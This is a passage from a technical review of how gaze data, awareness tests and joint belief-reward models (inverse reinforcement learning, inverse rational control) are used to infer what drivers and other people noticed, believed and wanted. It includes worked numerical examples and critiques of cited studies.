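| Freeze and ask (SAGAT) | Forgotten or misplaced objects count as unnoticed; people who expect questions may watch more carefully |
| Recognition test after parking | More time to forget; lucky guesses count as noticing |
| Button press on noticing | Late or forgotten presses count as unawareness; the extra task may make people search for things to report |
| Questions while driving (Daze, SPAM) | Few objects covered; Daze makes drivers look away from the road |

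### Ninety-one left turns

*Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020) reports a recognition test given to 13 drivers in ordinary traffic in Delft, the Netherlands. The car had an eye tracker with a typical error of 1.2 degrees and cameras that followed other road users. The drivers made 91 left turns at busy intersections. After each turn, they parked and looked through about 20 pictures on the car's screen. On average, 8 showed road users they had just met and 12 showed others from an earlier session at the same place.

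One of the researchers judged which road users were relevant to the turn, for example because the driver had to give way to them. The drivers' gaze came within 2 degrees of 72.8 percent of the relevant road users and 27.8 percent of the irrelevant ones. A minute after leaving the intersection, drivers recognized 36.1 percent of the relevant road users and 19.4 percent of the irrelevant ones.

At first sight, looking seems to have helped. Drivers recognized 35 percent of the road users they had fixated and 24 percent of the rest. But they both looked at relevant road users more often and recognized them more often. The paper's counts make it possible to separate the two groups:

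| Closest the gaze came | Relevant road users | Share recognized | Irrelevant road users | Share recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 degrees | 257 | 40% | 98 | 21% |
| 2 to 10 degrees | 64 | 42% | 122 | 21% |
| More than 10 degrees | 32 | 19% | 133 | 18% |

Within 10 degrees, looking straight at someone made almost no difference to whether the driver recognized them. Beyond 10 degrees, drivers still recognized 30 of 165 road users, or 18 percent. They also picked 7 percent of the pictures of people and vehicles they hadn't met, so guessing probably explains only some of the 18 percent. Missed glances may explain another part, because the car's cameras covered 62 degrees and a look didn't count if it came before the cameras had detected the road user.

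Stapel and colleagues then predicted recognition from several gaze measures at once, including how long the driver's gaze had stayed at various distances from the road user. The predictions were right 72.8 percent of the time, but always predicting "not recognized" would have been right 70.7 percent of the time. The same measures identified relevant road users with 73.1 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In this experiment, gaze was therefore decent evidence of which road users mattered for the driver's task, but very weak evidence of which ones she would recognize a minute later.

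### Forgotten or never noticed

The drivers failed to recognize 64 percent of the relevant road users, but they can't have overlooked all of those. Stapel and colleagues observed no unsafe driving and concluded that their test underestimates awareness. The pictures showed each road user with little of the surrounding street, and drivers rated the test's difficulty at 8.6 out of 10. A driver could easily remember giving way to a silver car without being able to say which of two silver cars it was.

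Leaving guesses aside, the chance of recognition is

P(recognized) = P(noticed) × P(recognized later | noticed)

The 40 percent figure for relevant road users within 2 degrees would result whether drivers noticed 40 percent of them and forgot none, or noticed all of them and forgot 60 percent.

This difference matters a lot for a learner trying to infer the reward, because the learner needs to know what the driver believed when acting. A driver who noticed a cyclist, let him pass and then forgot him knew about the cyclist when acting, but a test a minute later would not show this.

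Researchers disagree about how much people forget in that time. Stapel and colleagues cite an estimate that working memory lasts only about 30 seconds, and Endsley's view that experienced people forget little in the first three minutes after a freeze.

In *Cell phone-induced failures of visual attention during simulated driving*, Strayer, Drews and Johnston studied people who drove in a simulator while talking on a hands-free phone. At the end, the drivers took a surprise memory test on the roadside billboards, according to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*. They had no reason to memorize the billboards, so the test shows what they took in without trying.

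Phone conversations made drivers worse at recognizing the billboards, and the eye-tracking data suggested that they paid less attention to whatever was in their central vision. The conversations also weakened implicit memory, which researchers test by checking whether having seen something makes it easier to identify later, without asking the person to remember it. Implicit memory would probably have been less affected if the drivers had taken in the billboards normally and only failed to recall them, so the result suggests that they took in less to begin with.

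### Testing the rule "looked at, so aware"

Biswas and colleagues avoided the memory problem by having drivers press buttons. In their virtual-reality simulator, 20 people made 80 drives of about four minutes each. As soon as drivers noticed a vehicle, they pressed one of four buttons to show its direction, and they used a second set of four for pedestrians and two-wheelers. The researchers counted each road user as unnoticed until they could match it to a press.

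Every route included at least one planned hazard. In one, much like the van example, a pedestrian was visible from a distance, disappeared behind an obstacle as the car approached, and then stepped into the road.

The labels are not completely independent of gaze. When a press could have referred to more than one road user, reviewers looked at where the driver had been looking to decide which one she meant. This could make gaze appear to be a better sign of awareness than it is. Even so, the simplest gaze rule did very badly. It counts a road user as noticed if the driver's gaze fell on it at any time in the last 10 seconds. These are the results for 16 drives by people who were not in the training data:

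| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unaware" | 52.99% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Looked at, so aware | 46.87% | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Handcrafted features | 65.47% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Learned model | 72.33% | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Precision and recall here refer to the "unaware" class, because a warning system has to identify what the driver has missed. Precision is the share of "unaware" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of unnoticed road users that the method finds. The first row fits this definition, since always predicting "unaware" finds every unnoticed road user.

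The gaze rule's reported accuracy, precision and recall are inconsistent, however. With 53 percent of road users unnoticed, a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.54 for the "unnoticed" class imply an accuracy of about 34 percent. If the two figures are for the "aware" class instead, they imply about 42 percent. It is safest to ignore the precision and recall, but the reported accuracy and both implied ones are below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

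Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with their freeze test. They counted an object as noticed if the person's gaze stayed within 2.5 degrees of it for more than 120 milliseconds. This rule was right 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for always answering "not aware".

Part of the explanation is that drivers notice some things in peripheral vision and overlook others that they look at. The rule also wrongly counts a car as unnoticed if the driver noticed it 15 seconds ago and hasn't looked at it since, because in the button experiment a road user who stays in view remains "noticed" after the press. Distant road users cover so few pixels that a small tracking error can move the gaze point off them. The eyes also sweep across objects on their way to something else. When Biswas and colleagues left these sweeps in the gaze data for their learned model, its accuracy fell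 from 72.2 to 66.7 percent.

A bad rule can therefore waste useful gaze data. Zhu and colleagues tried every radius from 0.1 to 30 degrees to measure how well the rule could rank objects. It would rank a noticed object above an unnoticed one about 71 percent of the time. Their better models reached about 76 percent, a modest improvement. Some of the 71 percent may come from relevance, as in Delft, since people tend to look at relevant things and remember them.

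### What the better predictions use

Zhu and colleagues improved their models mainly by adding information about the objects. Accuracy was 62.0 percent with gaze and the objects' positions and sizes. It rose to 69.9 percent when they added details such as how much an object stood out from the background, how fast it was moving and whether its path crossed the driver's. Adding gaze measures for four areas around the point of gaze raised it to 71.5 percent.

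The last addition was a simple model of memory. It ranks the objects in a scene by how likely the driver is to be aware of them, then lowers that likelihood for objects below about seventh place. This follows the old psychological finding that people can hold about seven things in mind. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, to 72.4 percent, and the ranking of objects got slightly worse, so the evidence that this step helps is weak.

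The handcrafted features in Biswas and colleagues' table are a partial reconstruction of this approach. Their own network takes an outline of every road user and a map of the driver's gaze over the last 10 seconds, with older points fainter, and marks each road user as noticed or unnoticed.

The network may also rely heavily on size. Noticed and unnoticed road users were about equally common, but the unnoticed ones were usually farther away and covered only about a twentieth as many pixels in total. A program could do fairly well by assuming that drivers hadn't noticed anything small. Biswas and colleagues didn't report a version without gaze, so it is unclear how much of the 72 percent accuracy depends on gaze. Gaze must contribute something, because accuracy fell to 64.8 percent when the network received only the last 5 seconds of gaze data.

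This matters for reward learning because an object's size and contrast are evidence of what a typical driver would notice, but not of whether a particular driver was daydreaming.

### Looking without seeing

The clearest cases of people missing what they look at, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*, come from experiments that keep them busy with another task. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although the eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. On average, the radiologists spent 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it.

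Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, the researchers asked about anything unusual as soon as the radiologists had finished, and all of them saw the gorilla when they looked at the image again. A learner that treated a fixation as knowledge would have to conclude, implausibly, that 12 radiologists had noticed the gorilla and chosen not to mention it.

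Drivers make similar mistakes, known as *looked-but-failed-to-see* errors. In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025) had 24 people follow another car on a closed test road while reading text messages aloud from a *head-up display*, which makes text appear in front of the windshield. The drivers also had to call out when a brake light on the car ahead came on for two seconds, and when they saw a child-sized mannequin or a small wooden target beside the road.

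Drivers faced 576 of these events, completely missed 42 and reacted late to 18. They missed 4 of 144 with no text on the display and 15 of 144 with three-line messages. No driver completely missed the child. Gaze data were available for 38 of the complete misses, and in 33 of those the driver had fixated for at least 100 milliseconds on the thing she missed. The brake light accounted for 29 of the 33. It came on 192 times in the experiment, so drivers looked at it and failed to report it at least 15 percent of the time.

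The researchers analyzed gaze only for events that drivers missed or reported late, so the 33 and the 5 can't show whether looking at something makes a driver more likely to miss it. Drivers may have looked at nearly everything they reported on time as well. It is also hard to be sure that the drivers were looking at the light. The text appeared about 3 meters away, in roughly the same direction as the other car about 150 meters ahead, and an eye tracker that records direction can't easily separate the two. And since the drivers were reading aloud, they may have noticed some lights without managing to say so. On the other hand, they had practiced with the objects beforehand, and people probably miss more when they aren't expecting anything.

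Drivers judged their own awareness poorly. Afterwards, 68 percent said they had been aware of the lead car's lights "often" or "all the time", and only 8 percent said "rarely". Asking people how aware they felt is therefore a bad substitute for testing what they noticed.

These errors cause crashes on real roads. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite an analysis of British accident data in which looked-but-failed-to-see crashes were the third most common type. Expectations seem to be one cause. For example, a driver checking for cars may look at a motorcyclist and then pull out in front of him.

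The same paper also describes an eye-tracking version of a well-known experiment in which people watch a video of a ball game while a person in a gorilla costume walks through it. Some viewers looked at the gorilla without noticing it, while others noticed it without ever fixating on it.

*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six ways people can fail to see. People can also act on things they aren't conscious of, which is a particular problem for awareness tests. *Failure to see money on a tree* describes a task in which people searched for a particular shape in a pile on a computer screen. They often moved the right shape out of the way without recognizing it. They must have used some visual information about it, even though they would not have reported finding it. A driver could likewise steer around a pothole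 and honestly say she hadn't seen it. For reward inference, the information that guided her steering matters more than what she can report.

### Estimating awareness from noisy gaze

Researchers can't keep stopping a car on the road to question its driver, so some try to estimate awareness continuously. *MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that takes a video of the road and a noisy gaze record, and produces a cleaned-up gaze estimate and a map of what the person is aware of. The map includes things the person looked at recently. If someone looks at a car and then at a sign, the car's value on the map stays high for a while and fades gradually, moving with the car through the scene.

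To train the model, the researchers recorded 23 people watching driving videos. They didn't test what these viewers had noticed. Instead, other people watched replays with the viewer's gaze marked by circles, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the viewer was aware of a chosen spot. Training also adds this penalty for every point where the viewer looked:

(M − 1)²

M is the estimated awareness at that point, from 0 to 1, so the penalty disappears only when M is 1. Both sources of training data therefore link awareness to gaze. A viewer who stared at a pedestrian without noticing him would probably get a high awareness rating, and the model would learn to produce a high estimate too.

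Gopinath and colleagues report that MAAD had an average squared error of about 0.14 compared with the ratings, while a simpler method based on blurred gaze points had errors of 0.36 to 0.46. The simpler method is a weak baseline, because always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. When the researchers trained MAAD without the ratings, its error rose to 0.26. The "looked at, so aware" penalty was evidently not enough even to reproduce other people's guesses about awareness.

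Several systems from 2026 focus on identifying the object a driver is looking at. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) predicts that object from the driver's face and a list of objects in the scene, and describes gaze as an alternative measure of situational awareness. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) calls the point of gaze a window into the driver's awareness of traffic. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) uses face images to find the driver's gaze target in the view ahead.

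Better systems of this kind would make records of fixations more reliable, but they would not show whether the driver noticed what she fixated on. *Eyes on the Road* (2026), a study of motorcycle riders in Indian traffic, warns that measures based only on fixations may misrepresent attention.

### How the two errors distort the reward

Suppose a driver looks at a pedestrian and keeps going. The learner compares two possible rewards, one in which she cares about pedestrians and one in which she doesn't. If she knows the pedestrian is there, she keeps going 1 percent of the time if she cares and 90 percent of the time if she doesn't. A learner that assumes she knows about everything she fixates on will therefore treat her action as 90-to-1 evidence that she doesn't care.

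Now let m be the chance that she looked at the pedestrian without noticing him, and suppose that she always keeps going if she hasn't noticed him. The ratio becomes

((1 − m) × 0.90 + m) / ((1 − m) × 0.01 + m)

If m is 0.15, roughly the rate for brake lights in the head-up display study, the strength of the evidence falls from 90:1 to less than 6:1. Even if m is only 0.02, it falls to about 30:1. The ratio cannot exceed 1/m, however strongly the two kinds of driver differ when they know about the pedestrian, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least m.

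A driver's lapses are often not independent of each other, so more episodes may not strengthen the evidence. A driver who reads messages on every trip may overlook pedestrians on every trip, and a learner that treats each lapse as a separate choice will become very confident that she doesn't care about pedestrians.

The other error, "not fixated, so unknown", can also produce a false preference. Suppose a driver slows down beside a parked van because she noticed a pedestrian 15 degrees from her point of gaze. A learner that assumes she didn't know about him will attribute her slowing to something else, such as a dislike of driving fast past parked vans. Say that a driver with this dislike slows down half the time, whether or not anyone is there. A driver who cares only about pedestrians slows down 99 percent of the time if she knows about one and 5 percent of the time otherwise. The learner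 will then favor the nonexistent dislike by 10 to 1. If it allows a 20 percent chance that she noticed the pedestrian without looking at him, the ratio drops to about 2 to 1.

If the driver sees the pedestrian out of the corner of her eye and carries on anyway, the same assumption will make the learner miss a real preference, because it models her as unaware of him.

A learner can reduce both errors by assigning a probability that the driver noticed each road user, instead of deciding yes or no from fixation. That probability is hard to choose because it depends on what the driver is doing and what there is to notice, as in the head-up display study.

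## Models that infer beliefs and rewards together from looking and acting

The chance that a driver noticed a pedestrian is hard to set in advance, so some researchers jointly estimate what people believed and what they wanted from their behavior. The fullest models also treat looking as a choice. Where people look, and for how long, is then evidence about how unsure they are, how much is at stake and how much time and effort looking takes.

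*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one version of the idea. A person first picks an attention policy, which sets how likely they are to perceive each signal in each state of the world. They pick the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting the cost of the information, then act on what they perceive.

### Ordering a test

Ordering a medical test is an unusually clear case of choosing to look, because the order leaves a written record. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) studies people who must decide how much evidence to gather before committing to a decision. A doctor, for example, weighs the accuracy of a diagnosis against the delay and expense of more tests. The learner infers how much each consideration mattered from which tests the doctor ordered and when the doctor stopped. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning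 using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a related method for estimating both what an agent wants and how burdensome it finds gathering information.

Test orders can distinguish between doctors who would make the same treatment decisions. Suppose the loss from treating a patient is 1, whether or not the patient is ill, and the loss from leaving an ill patient untreated is C. One doctor thinks 1 in 3 such patients are ill and puts C at 2. Another thinks 1 in 21 are ill and puts C at 11. Like the pessimist and the optimist in the braking example, they would make the same decision given the same evidence, and neither would treat without further evidence.

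A perfectly accurate test would let each doctor treat only the ill patients. If p is the share of patients a doctor thinks are ill, the test is worth

p × (C − 1)

because p is the chance that it changes the decision and C − 1 is the saving when it does. This comes to 0.33 for the first doctor and 0.48 for the second. If the test costs 0.4, only the second doctor will order it, and the learner can tell them apart.

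The learner has to know the penalty for ordering the test on the same scale as the other penalties. If the test carries a penalty of only 0.3 for the first doctor and 0.4 for the second, both will order it. This is a bigger problem with drivers, because nobody knows how large a penalty half a second of looking away from the road carries for a particular driver. Unlike a test, a glance also leaves no written result.

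### Where gaze enters the inference

For a driver, let b₀ be her belief at the start, σ the amount of noise in her perception and R her reward, which now includes the cost of looking. At each step t she chooses where to look, gₜ, gets an observation oₜ of the state sₜ, updates her belief to bₜ and takes an action aₜ. The learner has a record of the states, the gaze and the actions. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the unknowns, the joint posterior is

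P(R, b₀, σ | s, g, a) ∝ P(R, b₀, σ) × Σₒ Πₜ P(gₜ | bₜ₋₁, R) × P(oₜ | sₜ, gₜ, σ) × P(aₜ | bₜ, R)

The learner has no record of what the demonstrator observed, so it sums over every sequence of observations she might have had. For each sequence, it computes the beliefs she would have held and how well they explain what she did.

Gaze appears in two of the three factors. In P(oₜ | sₜ, gₜ, σ), it limits what she could have observed. If her eyes were 30 degrees away from the pedestrian, she is unlikely to have seen him sharply, so the learner should give little weight to sequences in which she did. In P(gₜ | bₜ₋₁, R), where she looked is a choice that depends on her existing beliefs and her rewards. This factor can help the learner separate the two, as the test orders did for the doctors, but only if the learner has a good theory of why people look where they do.

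### Walking past the first food truck

A learner that knows the layout of a scene can sometimes work out what a person saw, even without an eye tracker. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) use this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their best-known example, a student leaves a building to buy lunch from a food truck. The Korean truck is in plain view, but another building hides a second parking spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

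Most people watching would guess that the student wanted the Mexican truck, which wasn't there that day, and thought it might be around the corner. The model reaches the same conclusion by Bayes' rule. It assigns higher probability to combinations of preferences and starting beliefs under which the walk makes sense, updating each belief when a parking spot comes into view.

The path still leaves beliefs and desires partly tangled. Suppose going to the corner costs the student 1 unit of effort. Turning back shows that the student prefers Korean food to Lebanese, so the detour was worthwhile only if

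m × (value of Mexican − value of Korean) > 1

where m is the probability the student gave to the Mexican truck being there. A student who thought the chance was 50 percent needs to prefer Mexican food by more than 2 units, and one who thought it was 10 percent needs to prefer it by more than 10. The researchers also tested inferences about percepts, in which observers had to judge from someone's path what that person had seen.

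The model's judgments were close to those of human observers. This is good evidence about how people interpret each other, but the students were animated figures with no real beliefs, so the experiment couldn't test whether the observers were right. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, point out that the hidden facts in this work stay fixed and become fully known once the person observes them. Inference is harder on a street, where a pedestrian behind a van can walk away, and a driver can look around the van and still miss him.

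*MMToM-QA* (2024) describes a later model that also infers goals and beliefs together. The model keeps a separate belief about the location of each object and updates it with the part of the scene the agent could observe. A language model helps estimate how likely each action is for a given goal and belief. Like the food-truck model, the *MMToM-QA* model derives the agent's observations from the scene, so it cannot represent an agent failing to notice an object that was in view.

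### Reward maps from visual search

Fixations can also be the actions whose reward the learner infers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 10 people as they searched 6,202 photographs for 18 kinds of object, making about 300,000 fixations. The researchers then trained two networks against each other. One generates fixations, and the other estimates the probability D that a fixation came from a person. The reward for making fixation a when the viewer's state is S is

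r(S, a) = log D(S, a)

A fixation that looks 90 percent likely to be human gets a reward of −0.11, and one that looks 20 percent likely gets −1.61. The resulting reward maps are high where a person would probably look next, which makes them useful for predicting gaze but hard to interpret as what the person wants. In an earlier version of the model, described in *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning* (Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the rewards led to fixations along walls when the target was a clock. People searching for a clock look at walls because they expect clocks to hang there, so the reward map contains their expectations as well as their goal.

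There is also a technical reason for caution. If the first network imitated people perfectly, the second could do no better than chance, and D would be 0.5 for every fixation. The reward would then be the same everywhere, even though the searchers still wanted to find the clock.

Yang and colleagues' model represents what the viewer believes with 134 maps, one for each category of object or background, such as forks or walls. It starts with maps L made from a blurred copy of the photograph. After each fixation, it replaces a circle around the gaze point with the same area from maps H, made from the sharp photograph:

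Bₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × H + (1 − Mₜ) × Bₜ

Mₜ is 1 inside the circle and 0 outside it. Image-recognition software produces both L and H, so the gaze points are the only part of these maps that comes from the viewer. Two people who fixate the same places in the same order get identical belief maps, even if one of them was thinking about something else. The rule also assumes that people take in everything inside the circle and never forget it.

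The researchers made these choices to give the learner usable information. Zelinsky and colleagues, whose model also accumulates sharp views, say that people can't retain such detail after their eyes move on. When training their models, both teams also left out searches that ended in a wrong answer. In Zelinsky and colleagues' test images, people wrongly answered that there was no microwave in 9 percent of searches and no clock in 6 percent. Such mistakes would be a good test of a belief map, because the map may show a clock that the person never noticed.

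### Eyes that follow a vanished target

Gaze gives more direct evidence of belief when people look at a place where there is nothing to see. In the *firefly task*, a target flashes on the ground of a virtual landscape and disappears. The subject steers toward it with a joystick and stops where they think it was. The landscape has no landmarks, only short-lived specks on the ground whose motion shows how the subject is moving, so the subject has to keep adding up their own movements to know where the target is.

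*Tracking the Mind's Eye* (Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues, 2020) tested three monkeys and five people on this task. The researchers calculated where the eyes would point if they stayed on the target's true location and compared this with the recorded eye positions. Their tracking index is the square root of the share of variation in eye position that the calculation explains, so 1 is a perfect match.

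| | First half-second after the target vanished | Last half-second of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The late values are above chance but, when squared, explain only about 12 percent of the variation in eye position for monkeys and 3 percent for people. The index should decline somewhat if the eyes follow where the subject *believes* the target is, because small errors add up and the belief drifts away from the truth. But it would also fall if the eyes gradually stopped following anything.

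The link with performance favors the first explanation. At the end of steering, the index was higher on trials in which the subject stopped close enough to the target, by 0.19 for monkeys and 0.13 for people. The researchers also replayed the monkeys' own trials to them without the joystick. The index was 0.08 during the replay, compared with 0.27 during steering, so a reflex response to the moving ground can't explain most of the effect. For one monkey the difference was small, and the researchers suggest that it may have been mentally performing the task during the replay.

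Gaze is a much weaker guide to belief on a single trial. The correlation between how far the subject's gaze was from the target and how far from the target the subject stopped was only 0.14, compared with 0.04 when the researchers shuffled trials with similar target distances. A learner could use many trials to estimate how uncertain a subject usually is, but it should not rely heavily on one look to infer a particular mistaken belief.

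Eye movements also seem to help with the task. When five people had to keep their eyes on a fixed cross, the correlation between the target's distance and the distance they traveled fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Asking demonstrators to keep their eyes still may therefore change what they know.

More recent work extends the result to decisions. Choi, Alefantis and colleagues (2026), in *Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, showed people and monkeys two goals one after the other. Subjects sometimes switched to the second goal, trading off their uncertain memory of a location against the effort of getting there, and their eye movements predicted the switch. *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* reports that people in virtual mazes divided their gaze between the goal and important parts of the route, depending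 on how complex the maze was. A learner that treated every look as evidence of where the person believed the goal was would misinterpret the looks at the route.

### Fitting mistaken beliefs and private costs

*Inverse rational control* infers a subject's beliefs about a task, along with their rewards and costs. It assumes that the subject acts sensibly given what they believe, which may be wrong. The experimenter knows the true rules of the task, φ, and estimates the subject's version of them, θ, which also includes the rewards and costs.

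Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, applied it to the firefly task. They first trained a neural network to play the game under many possible values of θ. Given any θ and a belief about the target's location, the network outputs the best action. To fit a particular subject, the program starts with a guess at θ and generates 50 sequences of observations that the subject might have had. It then adjusts θ to raise the average over these sequences of

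Σₜ [log P(oₜ | sₜ, θ) + log P(aₜ | bₜ, θ)]

and repeats the process with the new θ. The two terms correspond to the observation and action factors in the joint posterior. The gaze factor is missing because Kwon and colleagues didn't use eye position. Adding it would mean multiplying in the probability of each recorded eye position given the believed target location, which would favor observation sequences that put the belief near the point of gaze.

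The researchers tested the method on a simulated subject whose true θ they knew. With 500 trials of about 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates closely matched the true values. They did not estimate θ for the monkeys or people from the eye-tracking experiment.

Wu and colleagues had earlier tested the approach on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the color of each box is an unreliable hint. Pressing a button to open a box reduces the animal's reward by 0.3, and food adds 1. The animal also makes wrong assumptions about the boxes. In the first box, for example, food appears with probability 0.15 per step when absent and disappears with probability 0.05 when present, but the animal assumes 0.2 and 0.1. It therefore thinks this box, if left untouched, contains food two thirds of the time, when the true figure is three quarters.

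In this experiment the learner had a perfect view log, with every color the animal saw, and 5,000 time steps of behavior. The fit was close, but it overestimated how often the animal expected food to appear and underestimated how often it expected food to disappear. These errors alone would have made the fitted animal press the button too much. The fit compensated with too high a penalty for pressing, so part of the error about belief became an error about reward. When the researchers simulated an animal with the fitted values, it pressed, traveled and waited about as often as the original.

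### Poor perception or a desire for light

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a learner can separate poor perception from what a subject wants. *Inverse optimal control* is control engineers' term for inferring a cost function from behavior. The learner gets only the subject's movements, not what the subject perceived, believed or tried to do with each muscle, so it keeps a probability distribution over the subject's belief and updates it after each movement.

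Their clearest example is a room with a light on one side. The subject has to reach a target in the dark part but perceives its own position with an error that grows with its distance from the light. The standard deviation of this error is

0.2 × distance from the light

so it is 1 unit at a distance of 5 and only 0.2 at a distance of 1. The subject first moves toward the light, away from the target, to find out where it is, and then goes to the target. A person watching might think that it likes the light.

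The researchers let the learner include a term c × (distance from the light)² in the subject's cost, where a positive c means the subject wants to be near the light for its own sake. The true c was zero. From 100 simulated runs, the learner with a model of perception found a c close to zero and roughly the right amount of perceptual noise. The comparison method, which had no model of perception, correctly found the target but also inferred a desire to be on the light side of the room.

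Straub and colleagues also simulated four other tasks, with 100 sets of costs and noise levels for each. The table shows the median error in the inferred values, as a percentage of the true ones:

| Simulated task | With a model of perception | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 11% | 93% |
| Moving to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

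Some of the difference arises because the comparison method needs the subject's actions, which were missing from the data, so it had to estimate them. In the reaching task, the comparison method still estimated the noise badly when it was given the true actions.

In the light experiment, the researchers gave the learner the light's location, the way perceptual error grew with distance, and the form a liking for light would take. The learner had to find only the strength of each effect and the target's position. The researchers warn that ambiguous solutions become a more serious concern as the number of unknowns grows. They also warn that the method will probably be inaccurate when a belief has several peaks, as when a driver thinks the pedestrian is either behind the van or already across the street.

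### When the two can be told apart

A small example shows what the learner needs. Suppose a target flashes 20 degrees to the right and the subject then turns toward it. Targets are usually near straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and the subject's view of each one has an error of 10 degrees. A sensible subject will combine the two and shift the estimate toward the center by multiplying what they saw by

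w = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

Suppose a target is 20 degrees away, and a subject who perceives it imperfectly turns 16 degrees on average. A second subject sees the target perfectly but dislikes turning. If this subject minimizes (turn − target)² + c × turn², the best turn is target / (1 + c), which is also 16 degrees when c = 0.25. A learner that assumes perfect perception will wrongly infer that the first subject dislikes turning.

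The scatter of the turns would help, because the first subject's turns vary by about 8 degrees from trial to trial and the second subject's don't. But if the second subject also has unsteady hands, with an error of 8 degrees, the turns look the same. The experimenter then needs to change something or measure something else:

| | Subject with poor perception | Subject who dislikes turning |
|---|---|---|
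| Average turn | 16° | 16° |
| Average turn when a brighter target halves the perceptual error | 18.8° | 16° |
| Average believed position of the target | 16° | 20° |

Brightening the target works only if it doesn't change the penalty for turning. Gaze could help with the case in the last row. If people's eyes rest where they believe a vanished target is, an eye tracker could distinguish the two subjects over many trials without any change to the task.

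Another option is to measure perception separately. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, estimated perceptual uncertainty from people's tracking of a moving target and compared the results with a standard test in which people choose between two displays. The comparison is valuable because the standard test doesn't depend on how effortful people find it to move.

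The study also shows how easily such estimates can go wrong. A choice between two displays involves two noisy views, so the researchers had to divide the measured uncertainty by √2 to get the value for one view. Their code multiplied by √2 instead, which doubled the result. In the 2024 correction, one model's estimates from tracking still differ from those of the standard test by an average factor of 2.39 in the five higher-contrast conditions. This may be because following a moving target is harder than judging a brief display. If it isn't, the model's estimate of perceptual uncertainty is off by more than a factor of two, and its estimates of the costs could be wrong as well.

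### How a wrong assumption becomes a false reward

In their recovery tests, Kwon, Wu, Straub and their colleagues simulated subjects with the same kind of model that they then fitted. The tests show that the calculations can work when the model is right, but not what happens when a person updates beliefs differently, misunderstands the task or has a kind of perceptual noise that the model leaves out. In those cases, the learner will still return the best-fitting reward, but part of the mismatch will appear as error in that reward.

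The firefly data contain a likely example of a misunderstood task. Before they got any feedback, the five people steered too far. Their stopping distance rose by 1.21 meters for each extra meter to the target, and their turning angle by 1.78 degrees for each extra degree. A learner that assumed the people knew exactly how far they had moved would infer that they wanted to stop beyond the target. With feedback, the figures fell to 0.95 and 1.15, and they stayed close to those values (1.03 and 1.2) after the feedback stopped. It is much more plausible that people had misjudged their own movement than that they briefly wanted to overshoot.

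Wrong assumptions about memory can have the same effect. Suppose a driver checks her mirror, forgets what she saw and checks it again two seconds later. If a model assumes she remembers perfectly, as the belief maps in visual search do, she has little reason to look again when the traffic behind her changes slowly. The model can explain the second look only by wrongly inferring that her reward has a smaller penalty for looking or a larger one for a collision from behind. Fitting the same recordings with a model that includes forgetting would at least show whether the inferred penalties depend on the assumption about memory.
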